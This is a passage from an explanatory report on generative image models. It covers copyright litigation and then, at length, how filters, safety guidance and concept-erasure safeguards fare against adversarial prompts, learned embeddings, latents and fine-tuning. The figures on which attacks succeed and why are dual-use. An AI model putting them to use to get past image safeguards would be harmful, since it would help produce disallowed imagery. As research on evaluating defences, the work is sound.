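The argument is therefore strong for images that someone has recovered and weak for the rest. It also doesn't settle whether a developer has infringed, because the law may allow the copying. In August 2024, US judge William Orrick let a version of the argument proceed against Stability AI. He refused to dismiss a claim by the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists that Stable Diffusion contains their works in mathematical form. At that stage he had to decide only whether the claim was plausible.

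### Getty Images v Stability AI

The British court heard a different argument, although its decision is often described as a rejection of this one. Getty Images, a stock photo agency, accused Stability AI of scraping millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) in the High Court of Justice on 4 November 2025. By then, Getty had abandoned its claims about training and about copies in the output.

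Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying Getty's images during training, but argued that none of the copying happened in the UK. Its witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that the training ran on cloud servers elsewhere. Getty has a separate lawsuit in the United States, where most of the training took place.

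Getty dropped the output claim after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the disputed pictures. Blocking a limited number of prompts was probably not much of a victory, according to Mondaq. The blocks also don't affect people who run the model on their own computers.

Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. British law prohibits importing or distributing an "article" that the person knows or has reason to believe is an infringing copy. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the weights involved copying its photographs, so the weights were an infringing copy as soon as they existed.

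The judge agreed with Getty on some important points. She held that an article can be intangible, because Parliament meant to protect authors whose works people copy electronically, including in the cloud. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that she also treated making the weights available for download in Britain, and the downloads that followed, as importation. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it.

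But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work, however briefly. She relied on a 2004 case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy during the fraction of a second when it held copied data. She concluded that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never contained one of Getty's works and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

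That conclusion does not directly answer Cooper and Grimmelmann, because Getty had not made their argument. Getty expressly did not claim that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its photographs or stored any copies of them. The judge noted that the technical experts on both sides agreed the model can produce nearly identical versions of training images. She also noted that she had no evidence that it had memorised any of the Getty works in the case.

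The judgment therefore doesn't decide cases where a claimant can show that a model reproduces a particular photograph. The judge's interpretation might help such a claimant if memorising a photograph counts as storing it under British law, which is still an open question. The model would then contain a copy, and the fact that the copy is intangible would be no defence.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She said the legal point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the key question is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. If Getty wins, copyright owners could challenge models in Britain without proving memorisation, even if the models were trained abroad.

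The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still treated the appeal as undecided on 23 November.

### What the court found about watermarks

Getty won a small part of its trade mark case. Every picture on its websites carries a grey translucent banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, a company it owns. Stable Diffusion generated some pictures with similar banners. Because the same banner appears on many different photographs, a model can learn to reproduce it without memorising any of them.

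Getty needed to show that Stability had used an identical sign for identical products, or a sign similar enough to confuse people. It didn't need to show that Stable Diffusion had copied a photograph, because trade mark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from. Wilkins (2025) reports in a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory that the judge found infringement for a limited number of images. Some of the iStock watermarks were identical to the real ones, but she found only one infringing Getty watermark, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025).

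The findings cover only versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty also argued that the watermarks damaged its reputation. Its evidence included sexual images of the singer Miley Cyrus, but the judge didn't consider them enough to prove such harm in real life, according to *Major win for Stability AI in UK* on the legal blog chatgptiseatingtheworld. Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, write that the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings.

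The judge described her findings as "extremely limited", partly because Getty's examples came from its own investigation and not from ordinary users. The few proven cases therefore don't show that watermarks were rare. In internal messages, Stability's employees had discussed how common the watermarks were, and these messages were part of the evidence that the company knew the training data included Getty's images.

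### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

On 11 November 2025, one week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a very different conclusion about language models. It held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and that this made the models' parameters a reproduction under copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests.

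The court inferred memorisation because the chatbot's answers matched the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It did not matter that the lyrics existed in the model only as numerical values, since a person could make them readable again by technical means. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it allows copying for analysis but not the lasting storage of a work in a model.

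The Munich and London courts had different evidence before them. GEMA could point to nine works that came out of the model, while Getty could point to none and did not claim that the model stored any. The Munich court also applied German and EU law, and its case concerned text. A British judge might still have decided differently from the Munich court on GEMA's evidence, but the two rulings don't show that.

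The reasoning could apply to a diffusion model that reproduces a photograph from its caption. Copying may be harder to prove for a photograph than for a long lyric, because two photographers can independently take very similar pictures from the same place. A match in accidental details, such as the positions of passers-by, would help to rule out coincidence.

The ruling was a first-instance decision that OpenAI could appeal, and the EU's highest court has not settled the point. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises that court, gave a non-binding opinion in *Like Company v Google*, a dispute over news articles and Google's chatbot. According to Hannes Snellman, Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical in that case, but thought the data-mining exception would in principle cover training if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted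 out.

### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

In the most important American case about characters, Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney in California in June 2025. Warner Bros. is now a claimant too. The studios object to pictures of their characters, so the case doesn't depend on finding near-copies of particular film frames. The court has not yet ruled on infringement.

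Happy Mag's *Hollywood really doesn't want to reveal how much AI it uses* describes two of Midjourney's defences. One is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. The other is that the studios have "unclean hands" because they use AI in similar ways. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests.

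The current dispute is about Midjourney's responsibility for what its users do. In July, the company asked the court to remove the claims of contributory infringement, which accuse it of helping others to infringe. It relied on a Supreme Court decision about the internet provider Cox Communications (Lidgett, 2026, *Midjourney Seeks To Narrow Disney AI Copyright Claims*). The studios replied in August that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Moreno, 2026, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

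On 23 November, the judge indicated he was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney had encouraged its users to infringe. He also doubted whether he could resolve a dispute about Midjourney's public image gallery without evidence (Clough, 2026, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*). If Midjourney won this point, it would only shorten the list of claims.

Fair use could matter more. In 2026, a US appeals court rejected a fair use defence for the first time in a case about AI training, but the product was a legal search tool that returned existing text. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) emphasises that the court expressly left open the question of generative AI. Two trial judges in California accepted fair use for training language models in 2025, but one warned that a flood of AI-generated competitors could defeat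 the defence in another case. Neither decision was about a model that draws someone else's characters on request.

### Who is responsible for a contrived prompt

Developers often object that copies appear only when someone goes to unusual lengths to get them. How far this excuses the developers depends partly on whether the user or the model supplied the protected content. A user who types two generic words and gets Mario has supplied almost none of it. A user who types Mario's name clearly wants Mario, but the model still supplies his appearance. A user who uploads a picture of Mario and asks for a different background has supplied the character, and a model never trained on a picture of him might do just as well.

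A training caption pasted in word for word is a harder case, because the user is looking for a copy and few people would type that text by chance. But the caption supplies at most a few dozen bytes of the picture, so the rest must come from the model. By contrast, a specially constructed text embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, enough in principle to carry much of the picture, so a tester would need further checks to find out whether the image came from the weights.

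Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that what a model memorises depends on choices made in training, such as whether to remove duplicates, and not on adversarial users. Whether the public sees the copies depends on the design of the whole system.

Courts have also started to consider the developer's choices, but no decision so far gives a general rule. OpenAI told the Munich court that users were responsible for the lyrics in its chatbot's answers. The court disagreed, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models. It did not have to decide who would be responsible if a user had worked hard to extract the lyrics.

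According to Hannes Snellman's summary of Szpunar's opinion, a provider may be responsible if infringement is inherent in its business model or if it failed to take adequate measures to prevent it, but occasional accidents should not be decisive. This seems sensible for hosted image services. A company that blocks famous characters but misses a very elaborate prompt would have a good excuse, unlike one that advertises its ability to draw them.

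The law firm commentary published by IP Stars on the same case notes that a user may deliberately seek a reproduction of a protected work. Holding only the user responsible would make sense in that situation if the provider had taken reasonable precautions, but it would make much less sense when the user asked for a plumber and may not recognise the result as someone else's property.

This approach suits open-weight models less well, because the developer may never learn that someone has made a copy at home. The developer could still be responsible for distributing the weights, so it matters whether a model that has memorised a picture is legally a copy of it.

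Copyright owners also have practical reasons to prefer suing companies. Axel Scheffler, the illustrator of *The Gruffalo*, has threatened legal action in Germany against AI firms over generated pictures of his monster. Legal 500 expects he could easily show that British copyright protects his illustrations, but thinks choosing whom to sue may be an obstacle. A developer has money to pay damages but may be based abroad, while individual users are numerous and rarely worth suing.

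## How the safeguards hold up under adversarial prompts

The safeguards that developers can add after a model's main training all reduce disallowed output on ordinary prompts, at least on some tests. Adversarial prompts weaken most of these safeguards, some of them badly.

### Prompt filters and image checkers

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. A more flexible one converts the prompt into an embedding and compares it with stored embeddings of unwanted concepts, so it can also block a synonym that nobody thought to list. Stable Diffusion's early image checker made the same kind of comparison with the finished picture, using cosine similarity:

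$$\cos(v,c_i)=\frac{v\cdot c_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the picture and $c_i$ is one of the stored concepts. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The checker withholds the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

Suppose a filter blocks any picture that scores above a threshold of 0.20 for one concept. It would block a pornographic picture that scores 0.23 but pass another that scores 0.18. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would block both, along with a harmless beach photo that scores 0.16. No threshold avoids both kinds of error if harmless and disallowed pictures have overlapping scores.

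This kind of check also covers only the concepts on its list. The early Stable Diffusion checker looked for sexual content, so a graphic picture of a beheading could pass even without an adversarial prompt.

Prompt filters have a different weakness, which is that a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether the image will be inappropriate. For the I2P prompts, Schramowski and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between a prompt's toxicity score and the share of inappropriate images it produced. They also found no apparent link between particular common words and inappropriate images. A stricter word filter would therefore block more harmless prompts and still miss many that lead to disallowed images.

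An image checker doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt, so a euphemism won't get a picture past it if the picture still shows what the checker is meant to detect. The main drawback of image checkers is false alarms. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for removing nudity from a model and found that NudeNet often flagged pictures that were censored or not explicit. They replaced it with a judge based on LlavaGuard. A service that used NudeNet as its checker would have withheld those pictures.

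### Safety guidance

In full, the formula behind the safety guidance of Schramowski and colleagues, called Safe Latent Diffusion, is

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\left\{\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]-\mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]\right\}$$

where $c$ is the user's prompt and $h$ is the description of unwanted content. The factor $\mu$ decides where the correction applies, separately for each number in the grid:

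$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\left(1,\;s_S\left|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,h)\right|\right)&\text{if }\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,h)<\lambda\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ and the scale $s_S$ are settings that the operator chooses. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the paper's text describes a factor capped at 1, so this is probably a misprint. The full method also builds up momentum over several steps, which the formula leaves out.)

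In the earlier example, the network predicts noise of 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.28 with the unwanted description. The last two differ by 0.02. At medium strength, $\lambda$ is 0.01, which is smaller than this difference, so there is no correction and the estimate stays at 0.95. At strong, $\lambda$ is 0.025, which is larger than the difference, and $s_S$ is 2,000, so $\mu$ reaches its cap of 1 and the estimate drops to 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.35. At maximum strength, $\lambda$ is 1, so the correction affects nearly every part of the picture, including parts that show nothing unwanted.

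On the I2P prompts, the guidance cut the share of inappropriate images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at its four strengths. A simpler technique, which uses the prediction for the unwanted description in place of the prediction without a prompt, cut the share to 18%.

Guidance reduced inappropriate images much less for the worst prompts, which are the ones an adversarial user looks for, than it did on average. Someone who tried 25 of the I2P prompts without guidance could expect at least one batch in which 96% of the images were inappropriate. With guidance at maximum strength, the figure was still 60%. That is a fall of little more than a third, compared with more than three quarters for the average, though some of the remaining images flagged as inappropriate were false alarms.

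Kil and colleagues later tested the guidance on prompts that other researchers had designed to make Stable Diffusion produce nudity. A vision-language model labelled each picture as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt. The table gives the share of pictures labelled fully unsafe.

| Strength of guidance | 1,000 adversarial prompts | 151 adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
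| None | 63.8% | 74.2% |
| Weak | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| Medium | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Strong | 57.2% | 40.4% |
| Maximum | 46.1% | 25.8% |

On the larger set, weak guidance was worse than no guidance. The difference is too large to be chance, and the same thing happened on a third set of 79 prompts. It isn't clear why. Even with guidance at maximum strength, nearly half of the pictures from the larger set were fully unsafe.

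Safety guidance also takes more computing, because the denoiser makes three predictions at each step instead of the usual two. It lowers image quality too. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests on everyday captions, FID (lower is better) rose from 14.4 without safety guidance to 18.8 at maximum strength.

They also asked people to compare pictures made with and without guidance, and concluded that users slightly preferred the guided ones. But the 62% to 64% they report for image quality is the share who judged the guided picture "better or equal", so it includes ties and doesn't show a preference.

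Strong guidance may also ruin pictures. On 60 self-harm prompts from I2P, Kil and colleagues found that the share of acceptable pictures fell from 43% without guidance to 5% at maximum strength. They counted irrelevant pictures as failures, so the guidance could have produced nonsense rather than more self-harm.

Kil and colleagues' own method makes narrower corrections. The operator supplies keywords and example pictures for each kind of violation, paired with a harmless alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". The software then steers only the areas that match towards the alternative. This cut the share of fully unsafe pictures to 15.4% on the set of 1,000 prompts and 2.6% on the set of 151.

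It was less effective on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, where it raised the share of acceptable pictures on I2P prompts from 41% to 65%. About a third were still unsafe or irrelevant. All of these prompts predate the method, and prompts designed specifically against it might bypass it more often.

### Three ways to erase a concept

ESD, the erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the model towards a target computed with a frozen copy of the original, $\theta_0$:

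$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $c_e$ is the concept to erase and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. If the original model predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.28 for "nudity", then with $\eta=1$ the edited model learns to predict 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 for "nudity". The formula resembles the one for safety guidance, but the edited model needs no extra prediction at generation time.

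UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, avoids training altogether. It changes the matrices in the cross-attention layers that translate the text embedding into information for the denoiser. The developer chooses a replacement for each unwanted concept, such as "tool" for "weapon", and a list of concepts to preserve. In simplified form, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^{*}\rVert^2+\sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

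where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $c_i$ an unwanted concept, $c_i^{*}$ its replacement and $c_j$ a concept to preserve. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so a computer can calculate the edit in one go. Researchers call such a method "closed-form".

Both methods act on the words that the developer thought of, which can leave related words almost unaffected. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how far the model's noise predictions moved for that word and four related ones. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" moved a long way, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" hardly changed.

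Adversarially trained erasure tries to close these gaps by repeatedly searching for a text embedding that still makes the partly edited model draw the concept, then adjusting the weights so that embedding no longer works. Receler trains small additional modules this way, while AdvUnlearn normally trains the text encoder.

Searching for embeddings that bring back an erased concept takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared searches that used 100, 10 and 1 random noise samples. With fewer samples, the embeddings produced pictures less like the erased concept, which weakened the repair. The paper's method, S-GRACE, uses one sample but keeps the search close to the concept's meaning, and takes about four minutes per concept. An attack designed for each edited model succeeded 13% of the time with this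 constraint and 74% without it.

### What M-ErasureBench found

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) compared ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts and other kinds of input. The erased concepts were ten everyday objects and animals, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, rather than nudity or gore. For each concept, the researchers generated 150 pictures from five short prompts with 30 seeds each, and used an object-detection model to check whether the erased concept appeared.

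Without erasure, the target concept appeared in 96.1% of the pictures. Erasure cut this to 26.5% with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler. On average, adversarial prompts raised the figure to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE, undoing most of ESD's benefit and part of UCE's, but left Receler's almost unchanged at 14.8%.

Receler's effectiveness varied widely around its average, depending on the concept. Adversarial prompts produced no cats, deer or horses, but automobiles appeared in 79% of the pictures, up from 51% with ordinary prompts. Weng and colleagues suspect that automobiles are hard to erase because they look so varied. If they are right, nudity and violence may also be hard to erase, since they can look even more varied.

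Besides words, people can control an image model with a learned embedding, a set of numbers that software derives from reference pictures to represent a particular person or object. They can also edit an existing picture by converting it into a noisy latent and starting the generation from there. Both techniques have ordinary uses, and Weng and colleagues tested whether they bring back erased concepts.

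| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, with noise added to the reference pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Latent made with the erased model, no prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
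| Latent made with the original model, no prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent made with the erased model, concept named | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Latent made with the original model, concept named | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Learned embeddings recover erased concepts much more often when the attacker has access to the edited weights. With that access, the erased concept appeared in about nine out of ten images from ESD and UCE, and in more than half of those from Receler. Weng and colleagues say this kind of access is rarely realistic. That is true for hosted services, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it.

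The results for latents need more caution. A latent made from a picture of an airplane already contains much of the information needed to draw one. An editing tool that reproduces an uploaded picture is working as intended, even if it has never learned the concept of an airplane. The table still shows that erasure aimed at words doesn't stop users from reproducing an unwanted picture they already have.

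An attacker can prepare a latent without the exact model that the developer edited. Latents made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 brought back the erased concept in 89.9% of pictures from ESD, 78.1% from UCE and 90.5% from Receler. Weng and colleagues write that these rates are consistently higher than those for latents made with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for UCE the 1.4 latents had the higher rate, 95.2%.

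The paper also proposes a repair that, at one step of the denoising, finds the part of the picture associated with the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. For latents made with the erased model and no prompt, this cut the rates to 35% for ESD, 54% for UCE and 42% for Receler. The paper gives examples as evidence that picture quality survives, but no numerical measure.

### Attacks designed for the edited model

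Receler's good result under adversarial prompts doesn't hold against every attack. Weng and colleagues built their prompts with only one existing method. In tests on nudity, Yin and colleagues found that this method succeeded against Receler only 1.1% of the time. But a different method, which uses the edited model's weights to search for prompts, succeeded 42% of the time.

Li and colleagues ran similar tests, but the two papers' results for the same safeguards differ widely. The table shows the success rates for nudity of two attacks that use the model's weights, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. STEREO is another adversarially trained safeguard.

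| Erasure method | P4D, Yin and colleagues | P4D, Li and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Yin and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75.0% | 87.9% | 80.0% | 73.2% |
| Receler | 31.2% | 65.5% | 42.3% | 64.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.7% | 80.1% | 21.1% | 64.8% |
| STEREO | 29.6% | 45.8% | 31.0% | 14.1% |

The gap is largest for AdvUnlearn, probably because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoiser to make the comparison fair, whereas AdvUnlearn usually edits the text encoder. Few people would choose to use the version they tested. The differences for Receler and STEREO are harder to explain and may come from the attack or training settings.

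Each team also found that its own new method was the most robust. The same two attacks succeeded 14.8% and 12.7% of the time against S-GRACE in Yin and colleagues' tests, and 12.1% and 8.5% of the time against AEGIS in Li and colleagues' tests. These figures are encouraging, but the people who design a safeguard have little incentive to find the attack that defeats it. An independent team would need to test both methods under the same conditions.

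Yin and colleagues report that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to learned embeddings, like the methods in M-ErasureBench. Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with AdvUnlearn and tried five kinds of adversarial prompt, none of which succeeded more than 2% of the time. But learned embeddings succeeded 44% of the time, and a method that starts from a picture and uses no text succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 76% for the original model.

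Xiang and colleagues' method, VisualErase, trains on pictures instead of words alone. Each training pair consists of a picture with the unwanted concept and an edited version without it, such as a nude figure and the same figure in clothes. The model learns to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second, with or without a prompt. None of the seven attacks the team tried recovered Van Gogh's style. The highest success rate of any attack was 8% for Taylor Swift's likeness and 0.1% for nudity.

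Training without a prompt is a sensible defence against attacks that don't use one. But the method dates from October 2026, and these results come from its own developers, who tested it on a model from 2022.

Nudity may also be easier to erase than other disallowed content. Yin and colleagues' method cut the rate of violent images from 42.6% to 6.9% with ordinary prompts, but the two attacks that use the model's weights still succeeded about 38% of the time. For illegal activity, they succeeded 66% and 73% of the time. Images in both categories were classified with Q16, which often flags harmless images, so the true rates may be lower. Yin and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the complexity of the concepts, which is plausible because a picture of a crime has no single object to remove.

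### What robust erasure costs

A model can seem safe because its output is useless, as the damaged images in Leng and colleagues' study showed. Yin and colleagues produced an extreme case by removing the part of their method that preserves other concepts. The attack's success rate fell to zero, but FID rose from 15 to 87.

Kil and colleagues tested RECE, a closed-form method that edits the model repeatedly to remove what is left of a concept, on one set of 79 adversarial prompts. It produced no fully unsafe pictures, but 46% of its pictures were irrelevant to the prompt, which usually meant that they showed no recognisable person.

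SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to a concept, had a similar problem in Li and colleagues' tests. The two attacks succeeded 20% and 11% of the time, less often than against any other older method in the comparison, but SalUn's FID was 33.6, compared with 16.7 for the original model. More damage to the model doesn't necessarily bring more protection. Li and colleagues' own method had an FID of 17.4, while AdvUnlearn, which was much less robust in these tests, had an FID of 19.3.

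The results of Yin and colleagues also suggest that there is a trade-off between robustness and how well pictures match their captions, but not a strict one. The original model scored 31.3 for how well its pictures matched everyday captions. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, the most robust methods against nudity in their tests, scored 29.3 and 29.4. But CPE scored 31.2 and was almost as robust as AdvUnlearn. Across ordinary and adversarial prompts, the average success rate in producing nudity was 17.8% with CPE and 16.4% with AdvUnlearn.

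Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the trade-off. They penalise changes to the weights to preserve other concepts, and they found that this penalty worked against the erasure during much of the training. Their method reduces the conflict by adjusting the penalty's strength at each step. Some conflict is nearly inevitable with this kind of penalty, because it pulls the weights back towards the original model while erasure has to move them away. The conflict therefore doesn't show that erasing nudity must make the model worse at drawing unrelated things such as bicycles.

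Erasing a concept is most likely to damage related concepts. A model that can no longer draw nudity may also draw swimmers, classical statues or breastfeeding badly, and one that can no longer imitate Van Gogh may be worse at imitating other Post-Impressionists. When Yin and colleagues doubled the number of adversarial embeddings in each round of training, the attack success rate fell slightly, from 12.7% to 12.0%, and FID rose from 15.0 to 16.0. They explain that the extra embeddings cover more of the target concept but also distort related concepts more.

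Quality scores based on captions of everyday scenes would reflect little of this damage, as in the filtering experiment of Friedrich and colleagues. A better test would separately score the concepts closest to the erased one.

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Yin and colleagues also tested SDXL, but only with ordinary prompts for nudity. The nudity rate was 11.3% for the original model, 10.3% with ESD and 5.4% with S-GRACE. These figures are very little evidence of how well erasure on newer models would withstand an attack.

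### What companies disclose about hosted systems

Hosted services can combine several safeguards, but outsiders know little about how well each one works. The best sources are system cards, in which developers describe a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generator describes a chat model that can refuse a request, classifiers that can block the prompt, and further checks on the finished picture. The generator is autoregressive, so it can't use the kind of safety guidance described above.

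The card reports how often the system avoided producing disallowed pictures and how often it allowed acceptable requests. Reporting both is good practice, because the first figure alone would hide over-blocking. But OpenAI did not publish the test prompts, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or judge how difficult they were. Scores on test prompts also can't show how many disallowed pictures reach users in normal use.

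Independent benchmarks have the opposite limitation, since the researchers know the prompts but not the safeguards. For example, the low refusal rate that Zhu and colleagues found for GPT Image 2 could mean that its filters missed the harm or that OpenAI's policy allowed some of the pictures.

The most useful disclosure for a buyer or a regulator would be the results of a test with each safeguard switched off in turn. They would show which safeguards block most of the unwanted images and whether the others add any protection.

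### Why layers help a hosted service more

Suppose a service's prompt filter stops 90% of adversarial prompts, its edited model draws the disallowed content for 30% of those that remain, and its image checker catches 90% of the resulting pictures. If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3% of the prompts succeed. Someone who runs the same edited model at home without the two filters would succeed 30% of the time, a hundred times as often. (The numbers are invented.)

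In practice, the failures of different safeguards are partly correlated. If the prompt filter and the image checker both concentrate on nudity, a forged document or a neutral-looking guide to self-harm may pass both. But a prompt that gets past one safeguard can still be caught by another. A euphemism may pass a text filter and still produce a picture that the image checker detects, and a language model may easily detect the strange-looking text that defeats an edited model.

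The operator of a hosted service can also log failed attacks and learn from them, limit how many pictures an account may request, block a prompt that has become public and suspend people who keep trying. The user usually can't inspect the weights or supply an embedding, so the worst results for learned embeddings in M-ErasureBench don't apply. A service that lets users upload pictures for editing accepts a riskier kind of input and needs to check the uploads as well as the prompts.

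With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the outer safeguards and study what is left for as long as they like. Weng and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which fine-tuning on a few samples brought back erased concepts without an adversarial prompt. The developer can release a more robust version later, but can't recall copies already downloaded.

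## What a successful adversarial prompt shows about the model

When a tester gets an erased concept out of an edited model, it is tempting to conclude that the erasure only hid the concept. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The edited model drew the concept.
2. The input did not supply the concept.
3. The model had therefore kept it.

Suppose a developer erases churches from a model, and a tester finds an input that makes it produce a picture of a church. If the input was a few ordinary words, the details of the church, such as its windows and steeple, must have come from the model's weights. But if the input was a long list of numbers that software had adjusted until a particular photograph appeared, those details may have come from the numbers. Even when the input supplies very little, a model can sometimes draw things that appeared in none of its training images.

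### Inputs that carry the picture

A short prompt holds too little information to supply the detail in a photograph, but a text embedding can hold enough. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding has more than three times as many numbers as the latent that the decoder turns into the finished picture (which has 16,384 numbers). Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore expected that, with enough computing, software could find an embedding for almost any picture. They tested this on 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorised and got close copies of all of them, so recovering a picture this way does not prove that the model memorised it.

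The starting noise can carry a picture too. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took an untrained network with random weights and searched for starting noise that would make it reproduce pictures in Van Gogh's style and pictures of Taylor Swift. A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in up to 60% of the results and Swift in up to 88%, depending on the search method. The network had never learned from any picture, so the noise must have carried them.

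When Xiang and colleagues restricted the search to noise that behaved roughly as it does in normal generation, both figures fell to zero, but they still recovered erased concepts from models edited with each of the erasure methods they tested. This is better evidence that the models retained the concepts than a recovery with no control. But an untrained network is a weak control, because it can't draw anything. A stronger one would be a network that draws faces well but was never trained on a picture of Swift.

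*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* uses a different check, which assumes that if a model had really lost a concept, only very unusual starting noise could bring it back. But the noise that recovered pictures of erased concepts was about as likely as the noise for normal pictures.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Diffusion models normally start from Gaussian noise, and the likelihood of a particular grid $z$ of such noise is given by

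$$\log p(z)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

where $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the grid. Rearranging the numbers would leave the likelihood exactly the same but would normally produce a different picture. A grid can therefore be perfectly likely even though someone has fitted it to one photograph.

### Concepts the model composed or learned afterwards

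A prompt in ordinary words can't contain an image, but it can describe how to make one from other concepts. If a developer erases unicorns from a model and a tester gets one back by asking for a white horse with a horn, the model may have combined a horse and a horn. The safeguard has still failed, since it was meant to prevent pictures of unicorns, but the same prompt might have worked on a model that had never trained on a unicorn. Models could also combine other concepts to produce some violent scenes, since the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained without flagged images still produced unsafe ones.

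An erased concept can also come back because a user has taught it to the model again by fine-tuning on a few pictures. In that case, its return doesn't show that the erasure left anything behind. A few examples can be enough. *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained a text-to-image model only on photographs, with no paintings or drawings, then added a LoRA trained on a few works by one artist. In user studies and automatic tests, the adapted model imitated styles about as well as models trained on huge collections that included art.

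A tester who uses several Van Gogh paintings to recover his style might therefore have supplied the style. The comparison with a LoRA isn't exact, because a LoRA adds new weights, while many tests of erased models change only the input, which may let the tester add less new information.

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures avoids this problem. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports tests in which several erasure methods stopped Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing a chosen concept, such as Iron Man or a truck. After further training on unrelated images, the model could draw the concept again. Those images did not show Iron Man, and his armour is too distinctive for a model to produce by chance, so the erased model had very probably kept the ability to draw him. This required no adversarial prompt, so it can also happen to a user fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose.

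### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

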